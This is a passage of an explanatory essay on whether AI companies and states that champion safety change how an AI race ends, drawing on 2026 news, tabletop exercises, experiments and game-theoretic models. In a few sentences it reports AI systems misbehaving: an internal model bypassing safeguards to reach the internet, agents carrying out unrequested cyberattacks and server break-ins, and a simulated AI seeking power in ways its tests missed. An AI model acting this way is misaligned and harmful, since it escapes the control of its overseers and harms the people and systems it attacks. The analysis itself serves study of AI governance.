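# Safety advocacy by competitors in an AI race, and its effect on outcomes

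## What does it mean for a competitor to champion AI safety?

An AI race is a competition between companies or states in which each gains by reaching more capable AI before the others. Some competitors champion safety while they compete. They warn about the technology they are building, hold back their own models, ask governments for rules, or ask everyone to slow down. Whether any of this changes how the race ends is an open question. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which players act as governments and technology companies. In almost every session, at least one player championed safety. The facilitators thought this often helped to steer the game towards safer AI, but a good ending was "certainly not assured". They also could not rule out that some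 of these teams were cynically collecting "soft power", the game's measure of influence.

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A safety advocate is a competitor in the race, whether a company or a state, that publicly takes up AI safety as a cause, whatever its motive. The definition doesn't require sincerity because whether these competitors are sincere is one of the main points in dispute. It also excludes most of those who campaign about AI, such as academics, charities and former employees, because they aren't competitors.

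### The competitors and their declared positions

As of early December 2026 the main actors stand roughly as follows.

- Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models, wants a law that slows frontier development without stopping it, as its chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).
- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wants the laboratories to agree on limits to how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may outstrip people, a position that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman set out in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.
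- Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, supports the British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI; its chair, Demis Hassabis, endorsed the call on 30 November, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios column.
- xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, and Musk backed the direction of Amodei's first call for a slower pace in September, as Ya Libnan also records.
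- Meta, the owner of Facebook, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors that month, as NDTV Profit reported in *Robust Internal Control* (2026).
- The United States government treats winning the race against China as a top priority, and President Trump has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, a remark that WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* quotes.
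- The Chinese government is the other party to a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House took steps to set up in September, a move that Amodei applauds while asking Washington to keep its export controls on China.

These are declared positions. A signature on a voluntary accord, in particular, says little about what a company does inside its own buildings.

### Four things an advocate can do

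The easiest way for a competitor to champion AI safety is to issue public warnings. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) describes the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage that will test the human species. OpenAI warned in its November statement that even AI perfectly aligned with human values could end up beyond human control. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that carry no penalty and don't commit the speaker to anything. Public warnings are close to cheap talk but perhaps don't fully qualify, since a company that calls its own product dangerous risks attracting regulators and making customers nervous.

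Precautions directly burden only the advocate that takes them. Developers set out their ongoing precautions in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model has them. Anthropic added two more precautions in November. It delayed its next model's pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities) by at least six weeks, to January. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that it will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable successors.

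Such an act may be a costly signal, one that reveals a motive because an actor without that motive would sacrifice too much by sending it. It is hard to tell from outside whether a six-week delay is a large enough sacrifice. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues during the delay and will recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

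A developer might also spread precautions by adopting a safety practice first, so that competition for staff, customers and reputation pushes rivals to adopt it too. Amodei calls this strategy a "race to the top" and distinguishes it from hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Lobbying for binding rules puts the cost on every company that the rules cover. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists what Amodei wants in a law:

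- risk assessments each time a company starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally
- compulsory testing, with regulators able to block a training run or a release
- embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, meaning outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to build its successor
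- limits on training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety.

The proposed wait is at least four times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself. The comparison is loose because the two rules do not cover exactly the same models, but it shows why lobbying and precaution should be recorded separately. A company may accept a long wait only if its rivals must wait too. Asking for a restriction is also easier than following one, and the difference between the two waits is consistent with either explanation.

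Critics of such lobbying call it regulatory capture, in which an industry or firm shapes regulation to serve its own interests. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, applies the term to Amodei's plan. He argues, in remarks quoted by Ya Libnan, that large laboratories can absorb fixed compliance costs but the many small makers of custom models cannot. Part of this charge seems not to apply, because the law Amodei describes would cover only frontier companies. Amodei also opposes broad preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, so his plan would leave states free to demand more than Congress does. A firm seeking light rules would normally want preemption, though one seeking protection from smaller competitors might not mind going without it.

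The remaining form is a call for all competitors to slow down together. Most such calls in late 2026 ask for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. A slowdown can be required by law or agreed among the laboratories, and the two most vocal advocates differ on which they prefer. Anthropic wants the state to decide, while OpenAI's plan relies on standards that the laboratories would share. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* lists what OpenAI's plan leaves open: where the first limit lies, who would check it, and what happens to a laboratory that ignores it.

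Calling for a common slowdown differs from taking a precaution because it is conditional. A competitor can call for one in good faith and still continue at full speed until the others agree.

A single document can mix all of these. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei's September 2026 essay, warns of AI that improves itself, commits Anthropic to embedded evaluators, asks governments to require the same of other companies, and proposes coordination across the industry and then worldwide. Only the commitment to embedded evaluators bound the company, so whether the essay was cheap talk has no single answer.

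### A competitor compared with an outside campaigner

In September, Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned in a post on X and called for a pause in AI development. Anthropic was asking for slower development that same month. The two messages overlap a good deal, but Anthropic has several things that Coxon gave up when he left.

A competitor that champions safety has models to experiment on and the money to build more. When Vox visited Anthropic in 2023, researchers there were planning a deliberately deceptive version of Claude to test whether standard training methods would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said that a lack of opportunities to experiment on the most advanced models was badly holding back safety work. The belief is convenient for a company raising billions of dollars to build frontier models, as Vox pointed out, but it could still be true.

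A competitor also knows things that outsiders don't and that people in power want to hear. Shortly before his November warning, Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis and, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, pressed them on what they were seeing in their own research and what governments should be doing. A campaigner can also say what governments should do, but only someone inside a laboratory can say what its research is showing, and the prime minister has limited means of checking the answer.

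A competitor that champions safety also has an interest in winning. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's second essay, and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News. Before the listing, Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* that the leading companies were using safety to protect their position against smaller rivals and to please investors. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years.

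In the same article, Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's AI testing centre, makes the sharper complaint that the companies were not asking for more oversight from the centre and preferred to choose their own evaluators. Amodei's November proposals partly address this complaint by giving the testing to government agencies or licensed third parties, but OpenAI's proposals do not address it.

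A competitor's interest in the race can include who wins as well as money. Models of AI races include a quantity called enmity, which measures how much a competitor loses when a rival wins safely, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (as much as in a disaster). A campaigner who cares only about avoiding disaster has zero enmity towards everyone. Amodei does not fit that description, since he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and gives this as one of his reasons against a pause. His enmity towards another American laboratory is presumably much lower. Such an advocate could sincerely want to slow down alongside some rivals while trying to outrun others. An observer who expects him to treat all rivals alike will see hypocrisy where there may be none.

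### Sincerity, conduct and effect

People who argue about safety advocates often conflate three questions: whether the advocate is sincere, whether it behaves safely, and whether it makes the whole race safer. Any combination of answers is possible.

In his September essay, Amodei discusses an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, and he acknowledges that similar, less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic. If he means what he says, then a company can be sincere about safety and still run tests that go wrong, though its sincerity may make it quicker to admit them.

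Even if Rolfes is right that the caution is for investors, Anthropic has still moved its next pre-training run to January, and dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Diario TI. The extra weeks of security work are equally useful whatever the motive. Motive matters more for predicting what the company will do when caution no longer benefits it.

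A company that behaves safely does not necessarily make the race safer. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. The company says that the pause hurt its competitive position, and that a laboratory that slows down alone cannot know whether the others are doing the same. If the others did not slow down, OpenAI behaved more safely for a while but its rivals kept developing their models, and one with weaker safeguards might even have gained ground.

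The question about the race is the hardest, because answering it requires a comparison with a world that nobody can observe. Amodei accepts that standard, writing that he founded Anthropic on the theory that it could reduce the overall risk from AI below what it would be if the company did not exist. He concedes that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead "accelerates the field". Anthropic's good intentions are not evidence of which effect is larger.

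Two criticisms of AI companies' safety advocacy could hold even if no one at the companies is lying. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term. But he argues that its example draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and that Anthropic's "top" is far too low to justify the race to superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now runs an advocacy group, worries that the companies' talk uses up political will that could have gone into something better.

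## What happens to safety advocates in simulated AI races?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues review 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a simulated AI race, which three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Almost every game had a safety advocate, but no team with the most powerful AI ready to deploy ever held back because of an imminent danger.

### How Intelligence Rising works

Two of the game's four teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft or Tencent. Most teams have two or three players, and a full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

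Each turn covers about two years. A team can take two policy actions per turn, and its players can think up any action they like, such as signing a treaty, poaching researchers or stealing a rival's secrets. The team also divides its research and development (R&D) capacity among a tree of technologies, some of which make AI more capable and others safer. Capacity used for safety can't be used to get ahead, so a team's allocation is a better guide to its priorities than what it says.

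All teams commit to their moves before seeing anyone else's, and the facilitator then works out the results. A team may hide its policy actions or R&D allocation from the other teams, so a company can publicly promise restraint and break that promise without anyone but the facilitator knowing.

The top of the tree is what the designers call radically transformative AI, which changes society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. A dice roll determines whether such a system is safe. Several teams often reach the top on the last turn. Each then rolls separately, and the story ends badly if even one system is unsafe.

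### What the advocates did

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the advocates only briefly. Some teams took up safety midway through a game, perhaps because the players had begun to recognise the risks. The facilitators thought that advocates often helped, but they don't say how many games ended well with an advocate and how many without one. This remark is best read as the impression of three experienced observers, because it appears in a list of additional insights and not among the twelve recurring patterns that they identified together in a structured review.

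According to those twelve patterns, companies spent a good deal of time persuading both their own government and the rival side's that AI safety mattered. Some put R&D capacity into safety or set up joint safety organisations. But companies pursuing the most advanced AI put most of their capacity into making AI more capable, and either ignored safety until the very end or tried to get governments to share the cost. As they neared the most advanced AI, they hurriedly acquired the safety technologies they had skipped, while preparing to deploy. Deception was also common in the games. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance the frontier until all the safety research is complete, then carries on in secret.

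Government teams were generally more responsible than company teams, especially near the end of a game. Players who played China tended to prioritize AI that shared human values, and in games that China won, the teams had often reduced safety risks as far as they could.

In almost all games, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy whether it wanted to delay. No team delayed over imminent safety concerns, even though company players had spent much of the game talking about the importance of safety and many had a background in the subject.

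The advocacy may have been insincere, or a way to gain soft power. A sincere team might have deployed too, if it believed that its rivals were about to and that its own system was the safest. The players may also have wanted to see what would happen, since the session was nearly over. Any of these motives could lead a team to deploy, so the choice reveals little about which one the players had. It does show that several hours of arguing for safety did not commit anyone to acting on it when that required the greatest sacrifice.

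### An early pause and a late delay

The facilitators also noticed that pausing AI development frequently led to a better ending and had often prevented a catastrophe. This is consistent with the absence of delays, because the helpful pauses came before anyone had reached the top of the tree, when there was still time to check that existing systems were safe and rivals had turns left in which to join. A team on the last turn already has the winning technology and may suspect that a rival will deploy the same thing minutes later, so holding back could mean losing the game without preventing the disaster. By this standard, Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next pre-training run belongs with the early pauses, since it holds back a model that doesn't exist yet.

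Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that the early pauses were "perhaps less realistic", and they don't say whether one team paused alone or several paused together, which makes it hard to judge how a lone advocate would fare. Only a few games included an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. In those games the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply or cheat, and cheating was easier if the parties had put little effort into verification. Usually at least one party with substantial R&D capacity cheated. An advocate that secures a treaty therefore still needs to get inspections in place, but the players rarely prioritized auditing the companies.

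Governments that had acted firmly on safety early in a game sometimes moved on to other goals in later turns, and a change of president could wreck trust between states. Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race is very sensitive to changes of power in the United States, though safety can sometimes remain a priority if a government treats it as part of national security. For an advocate in a company, this suggests arguing for safety in terms that the next administration will also accept.

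A careful leader also had to worry that its rivals might attack it. In quite a few games, the runner-up tried to stop the leader from deploying, by cyberattack or by force. Strong safety work frequently came to nothing because the government that was behind started a conflict rather than accept a future built on its adversary's values. A low risk of accidents does little to reassure a hostile competitor. The facilitators came to think that a good ending often requires the two states to guarantee each other's autonomy beforehand. A company that champions safety can only ask the states for this guarantee.

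### What one careful team adds to the final roll

A single advocate may not be enough for a good ending. Suppose three teams deploy, the ending is good only if all three systems are safe, and the rolls are independent. The chance of a good ending is then the product of the three systems' chances of being safe. The numbers below are invented for illustration and don't come from the game.

| Situation | Chance that each system is safe | Chance that all are safe |
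|---|---|---|
| No advocate | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.125 |
| One careful advocate | 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.225 |
| One perfectly safe advocate | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| An average team that makes both rivals more careful | 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.245 |
| Three fairly careful teams | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.343 |
| A careful advocate that makes both rivals more careful | 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.441 |

The careful advocate improves the odds from one in eight to a little under one in four. Work on its own system can't raise them past one in four, because its rivals' risks remain. An advocate in this position therefore matters most through its influence on rivals. If a mediocre team persuades two rivals to be somewhat more careful, it does more good than an excellent team that persuades nobody.

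The table also shows how much a delay would have helped. If the advocate declines to deploy and the other two go ahead, the chance of a good ending is 0.5 times 0.5, or 0.25, compared with 0.225 if the advocate also deploys its 0.9 system. The advocate would be giving up victory to improve the chance by 2.5 percentage points. It's not surprising that no team delayed, although a team that cared only about safety should have.

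All of this depends on several teams winning. If only one team deploys, replacing a 0.5 system with a 0.9 system raises the chance of a good ending by 0.4 instead of 0.1, so an advocate has a much stronger reason to try to come first. Formal race models cover the single-winner case more carefully. In Intelligence Rising, shared victories were common enough that the facilitators listed "winners take all" among their recurring patterns.

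The assumption of independent rolls is also questionable. If all three teams used the same safety technique, their systems might succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, three systems with a 0.5 chance of success each would all succeed with a probability of 0.5. Shared safety research could therefore help both by making each system safer and by making it less likely that just one of them fails. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that some competitors should pay for common safety research even if others benefit without contributing. An advocate can improve its rivals' odds this way without convincing them of anything, but the rivals still have to use the research, and in some games they lacked the time or skill to adapt it.

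### How reliable is the record?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of their study's weaknesses. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper with Alexander Saeri, who led the structured review but ran none of the games. Players could propose any policy action, so a lot depended on how the facilitator ruled on the spot. A facilitator who expected advocates to help could have ruled generously on their proposals and then truthfully reported that advocates helped. The three also compared notes regularly, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers would be. They had written records for 17 of the 43 games and client reports for about a quarter, and relied on memory for the rest.

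Better record-keeping could remove some of this doubt. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) describes an exercise about the July 2026 incident in which AI agents on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The seven roles include an AI laboratory, a regulator and rival laboratories. In the runs that the paper uses, every player follows a fixed script because the purpose is to test the judge, so the results are not evidence of how advocates fare. However, the software logs each ruling with its reasoning and inputs. A similar log for Intelligence Rising would let outsiders check whether advocates received easier rulings than other players.

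In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, whose members tend to be very interested in AI risk. An advocate appeared in almost every game, but with players like these, that is weak evidence that one will appear in a real boardroom. The players' backgrounds also make their refusal to delay more striking, since people who already worried about AI risk chose to deploy anyway.

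There was no control group either. A proper test would compare many games with an advocate to many without, with the role assigned at random. Nearly every game had an advocate, so only a handful without one are available for comparison, and those probably differed in other ways too.

Some results also follow partly from the rules. The designers set up the game so that companies outrun governments unless the governments act early, so it is unsurprising that regulation came late. All the company teams represented large companies, and start-ups appeared only as outside shocks, so no team played a newcomer that joined the race to make it safer, as Anthropic says it did. The record therefore provides no evidence about whether such a company should exist.

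### When the advocate is a superpower

A second family of exercises, AI Futures, covers a shorter period in which events move faster. It grew out of *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI that improves itself becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. Steven Adler, an AI researcher, describes a session with about a dozen players, including a US president and one person who represented the whole AI safety community. Each half-hour round represented a few months. Adler played the AI, and dice determined its values. It would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity, though it was not evil. In these exercises, human advocates face an AI opponent that can respond to their precautions, which a safety roll at the end of the game can't do.

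Two AI Futures games each had a cautious, competent government but ended in opposite ways. In one, called Plan A, the American government led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, called Optimal China, the Chinese government was the cautious and competent one, and the AIs won easily when the other players behaved roughly as people expect their real counterparts to behave.

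The difference seems to have been bargaining power. The American government in Plan A could fall back on winning the race and accepting some risk of an AI takeover, so China was happy to take almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In Optimal China, the cautious government had less computing power and less international influence. Even if it put safety first and used every resource to catch up, it could still have nothing to offer a leader that didn't care about takeover risk.

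Safety testing did not prevent a bad outcome in the second game. The American companies tested mainly for flagrant misconduct, and their AI sought power in ways the tests weren't designed to detect. A company in that position could sincerely tell its government that its model had passed the tests.

This comparison rests on one game each, and the games may have differed in more than which government was cautious. The AI's goals vary from game to game, and an unlucky draw would have made Optimal China harder whoever was in charge. China might also have done better if it had pushed harder for a deal at the start, though the scenario begins only about nine months before superintelligence. China was also not a pure safety advocate in this game, since it regarded both American dominance of AI and the risk of extinction as unacceptable. That puts its enmity close to 1 and makes a compromise harder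 to find.

Intelligence Rising seems to give a more hopeful picture of a careful China, but mainly in games that China won. Together, the two exercises suggest that caution does more good when the cautious competitor is ahead, or at least has something the leader wants.

### Experiments with people and language models

A race much simpler than a tabletop exercise can be run many times, with hundreds of players. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played such a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round.

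*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reuses this game with language models. Whoever is further ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, or the two share it if they are level. A winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is the fraction of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

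Consistent safety is fragile under these rules, because a rival can beat a safety advocate by playing Unsafe just one more time than the advocate does. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, they tie and get 59 each, which is nine from the rounds plus half the prize. If one of them plays Unsafe once, it wins outright with 110.4, and even in the riskiest version it has only a 10 per cent chance of losing that. The player that stayed safe throughout gets less than nine.

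People played Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, although the researchers had expected the level of risk to matter. People's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either, but the other player's moves did. If a player was level in the race and had just played Safe, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8. A rival's Safe move made a switch to Safe more likely.

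This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to lead by example, but the researchers looked for the pattern only after their original hypotheses had failed, and they did not assign the rival's conduct at random. Players could only choose Safe or Unsafe, so the experiment leaves out persuasion, treaties and regulation, which make up most of what advocates do. Fernández Domingos and Han also found that people who had fallen behind were more likely to play Unsafe, although the statistical evidence for this was less consistent. Advocates fall behind by playing Safe, so they may be the first to switch to Unsafe.

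Language models could in principle supply the large number of runs that human exercises lack. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which uses models to simulate nuclear crises, notes that they can play thousands of games across varied scenarios. Researchers could run the same AI race a thousand times with a safety advocate and a thousand times without one. The results would be meaningful only if the models understood the race.

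Pham and colleagues tested that before interpreting how seven models behaved in races of two to five players. Models that recited the rules well sometimes lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated expected payoffs. Giving them correct arithmetic, or changing the labels on the two choices, could alter their later moves even though the rules stayed the same. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play also reacted differently to their rivals, and adding more players had no consistent effect. An advocate that succeeded among copies of one model might therefore fail among copies of another, and neither result would reliably predict how executives behave.

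*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses language models in a richer setting. Six simulated developers divide their budgets each month between R&D, safety and product, and spending on safety makes incidents less likely. Customers choose developers partly by their benchmark scores. Late in a run, the benchmarks give safety less weight than the customers' needs do, so a developer that chases scores has a reason to neglect safety. This could plausibly hinder a company hoping to win customers through safety, but the researchers set the customers' needs by hand. They describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, and they use it to study benchmark design, not how a race ends.

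## What do models of a race predict when one competitor puts safety first?

Formal models reduce a race to a few quantities, from which modellers work out what each competitor would do in its own interest. The modellers choose most of the numbers, so the results are a poor guide to how likely a disaster is. The models are more useful for showing which features of a race determine whether one careful competitor makes a difference.

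### A race in which safety costs speed

In one of the simplest models, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so adding safety reduces a team's speed by the same amount. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

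A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity, which is the same for all teams. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, and a high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

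The answer depends on what the teams know about each other. For μ = 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

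Adding teams makes the race more dangerous, and lowering enmity makes it safer. But extra teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats a large field. Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. A team that finds a rival close behind has a reason to drop its precautions, whereas a team that knows nothing about capabilities has to choose its precautions for the average case.

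### How safe can a leader afford to be?

When every team knows all the capabilities, the risk depends on the gap between the top two. Suppose the leader is ahead by a gap D and picks safety s. The rival overtakes if its own safety is below s − D. If it goes just under that, it wins, and its AI works with a probability of about s − D, which is also its payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). So it holds back as long as

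s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader can therefore set its safety as high as D/e, the gap divided by the rival's enmity, without being overtaken. If the gap is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can choose full safety.

With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If the leader is a safety advocate who insists on s = 1, the rival wins with a safety of just under 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls to just over 30 per cent.

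This outcome isn't an equilibrium, because the leader could win again by lowering its safety to slightly below 1, the rival would reply with a further cut, and so on until the leader was back at 0.3. The example works only if the leader has committed to its safety level in advance. Whether it would want to make that commitment depends on its own enmity, and the question is only interesting if that differs from the rival's. Armstrong and colleagues mention differing enmities as a possible refinement but don't work them out. A leader with an enmity of 0.5, facing a rival with an enmity of 1, gets a payoff of 0.35 by losing to a fairly careful rival and 0.3 by winning carelessly, so it should prefer to lose.

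Persuasion can do better than sacrifice if it reduces the rival's enmity. Halving the enmity to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety to 0.6, and the leader still wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds a related result, that when two states are only moderately adversarial, the one that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

A safety advocate can lower enmity without making competitors friendlier, because enmity measures how bad a competitor thinks losing to a rival is, relative to a disaster. A believable warning could in principle lower it as much as years of diplomacy. For example, a competitor that values victory at 1, and both a safe defeat and a disaster at 0, has an enmity of 1. If warnings convince it to value disaster at −1 instead, its enmity falls to 0.5.

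Doubling the gap to 0.6 would also double the leader's safety, which is the best argument for an advocate that wants to stay ahead. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, being ahead reduced Unsafe play, which roughly matches this prediction. But widening the gap can conflict with reducing enmity. If a measure widens the gap from 0.3 to 0.4 but angers the rival enough to raise its enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety drops from 0.6 to 0.5.

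The model also implies that the advocate may do more good from second place. If the advocate binds itself to s = 1, the leader can choose s = 1 too and still win, and the risk disappears. The advocate gives up very little, since it was going to lose anyway. But once the leader relies on the promise, the advocate can win by breaking it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, quote a promise of roughly this kind from OpenAI, where all three then worked. OpenAI said in 2018 that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

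### Adding a newcomer

Armstrong and colleagues study extra teams, but they give every team the same enmity. The analysis below extends their model by letting the newcomer have its own level of enmity.

Suppose again that a leader is 0.3 ahead of a rival whose enmity is 1, and a new team joins 0.1 behind the leader. If the newcomer's enmity is also 1, the leader's safety level falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 70 to 90 per cent. If the newcomer's enmity is one third or less, it tolerates a safety level of at least 0.3 from the leader. The old rival already limits the leader to 0.3, so the chance of disaster stays at 70 per cent.

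The limit of one third applies to the newcomer's enmity when the old rival's enmity stays at 1. If all three teams had an enmity of one third, the leader could have kept a safety level of 0.9 before the newcomer arrived, but only 0.3 afterwards. A friendly newcomer reduces safety most when the existing teams are already friendly.

Suppose a newcomer takes the lead itself, entering 0.2 ahead of the old leader, whose enmity is 1. The newcomer then wins with a safety of 0.2, down from 0.3 before it entered. Replacing the frontrunner makes this race safer only if the new lead is longer than the old one or the new runner-up is less hostile. That is a demanding standard for a company that joins a race to lead it responsibly, and whether real entrants have met it is a historical question.

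| Case | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader 0.3 ahead, rival's enmity 1 | Leader | 0.3 | 70% |
| Leader binds itself to full safety | Rival | just under 0.7 | just over 30% |
| Rival's enmity falls to 0.5 | Leader | 0.6 | 40% |
| Rival binds itself to full safety | Leader | 1 | 0% |
| Newcomer 0.1 behind, enmity 1 | Leader | 0.1 | 90% |
| Newcomer 0.1 behind, enmity ⅓ or less | Leader | 0.3 | 70% |
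| Newcomer 0.2 ahead of the old leader | Newcomer | 0.2 | 80% |

The 0.7 figure for the self-sacrificing leader assumes that safety and speed trade off one for one and that the rival knows the gap exactly. A rival unsure of the gap would cut its safety further to be sure of winning. The newcomer cases assume that capabilities are fixed and that the newcomer persuades nobody. All the cases assume that the race ends with the first AI, so a loser can't cause a disaster later.

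### When can a statement change the outcome?

In the examples so far, an advocate's words matter only if they bind someone or change how a rival values the outcomes. In some other races, a statement works simply because rivals believe it.

Askell and colleagues describe two companies that each either develop AI responsibly or cut corners. A company's choice depends on p, the probability it gives to its rival being responsible. Write a for its payoff when both are responsible, b when it alone is, c when it alone cuts corners, and d when both do. Being responsible pays if

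p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gets 4 if it alone cuts corners, 3 if both companies are responsible, 2 if both cut corners and 0 if it alone is responsible. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A company does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does, so it will cut corners however likely it thinks its rival is to be responsible. If an advocate convinced its rival of its good intentions, the rival would still cut corners, and would now expect to get 4.

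If the top two payoffs are swapped, so that a company gets 4 when both are responsible and 3 when it alone cuts corners, the race becomes an assurance game, or stag hunt. Each company now does better by being responsible only if it puts the chance p that the other will be responsible above ⅔. Two companies that each put p at ½ will both cut corners, although both would be better off if both were responsible. A statement that raises p above ⅔ can lead both to be responsible. It has to be credible, because a company that plans to cut corners also gains from a responsible rival (3 instead of 2) and so has a reason to say the same thing.

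Askell and colleagues' five conditions that favour cooperation also follow from the inequality. Trust raises p. The other four change the payoffs: a larger shared gain from being careful, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a worse result when everyone cuts corners. Different kinds of advocacy affect different conditions. For example, warnings make the result of everyone cutting corners look worse, while fines reduce the gain from exploiting a careful rival.

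Repeated interaction also helps, because companies can punish each other for cutting corners. A repeated prisoner's dilemma may therefore come to resemble a stag hunt. Early conduct might then matter more, and Fernández Domingos and Han found that players' first-round choices predicted their later ones. But Askell and colleagues note that very rapid AI progress would make the race more like a single round, leaving less time to retaliate. They also warn that a model with only two options is too simple, since companies can be responsible to different degrees and may cut corners unintentionally.

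Real competitors may be playing a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt at the same time. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses game theory to test AI models on safety, classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. Its designers based this on their own judgement and didn't measure any company's payoffs. If they are right, an advocate could persuade its rivals to adopt a common testing standard but still fail to persuade them to slow down.

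### A pause between two states

The kind of game that states are playing in an AI race may depend on how much they fear losing control of AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either race towards superintelligence or pause. The paper is a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

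If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. A pausing state adds no risk. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states C, which can be larger than anything a win would bring. The outcome also depends on the capability gap and on a measure of technological uncertainty, which in the formulas determines how reliably the stronger state wins. Four regimes follow:

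- Preemption, in which both states race.
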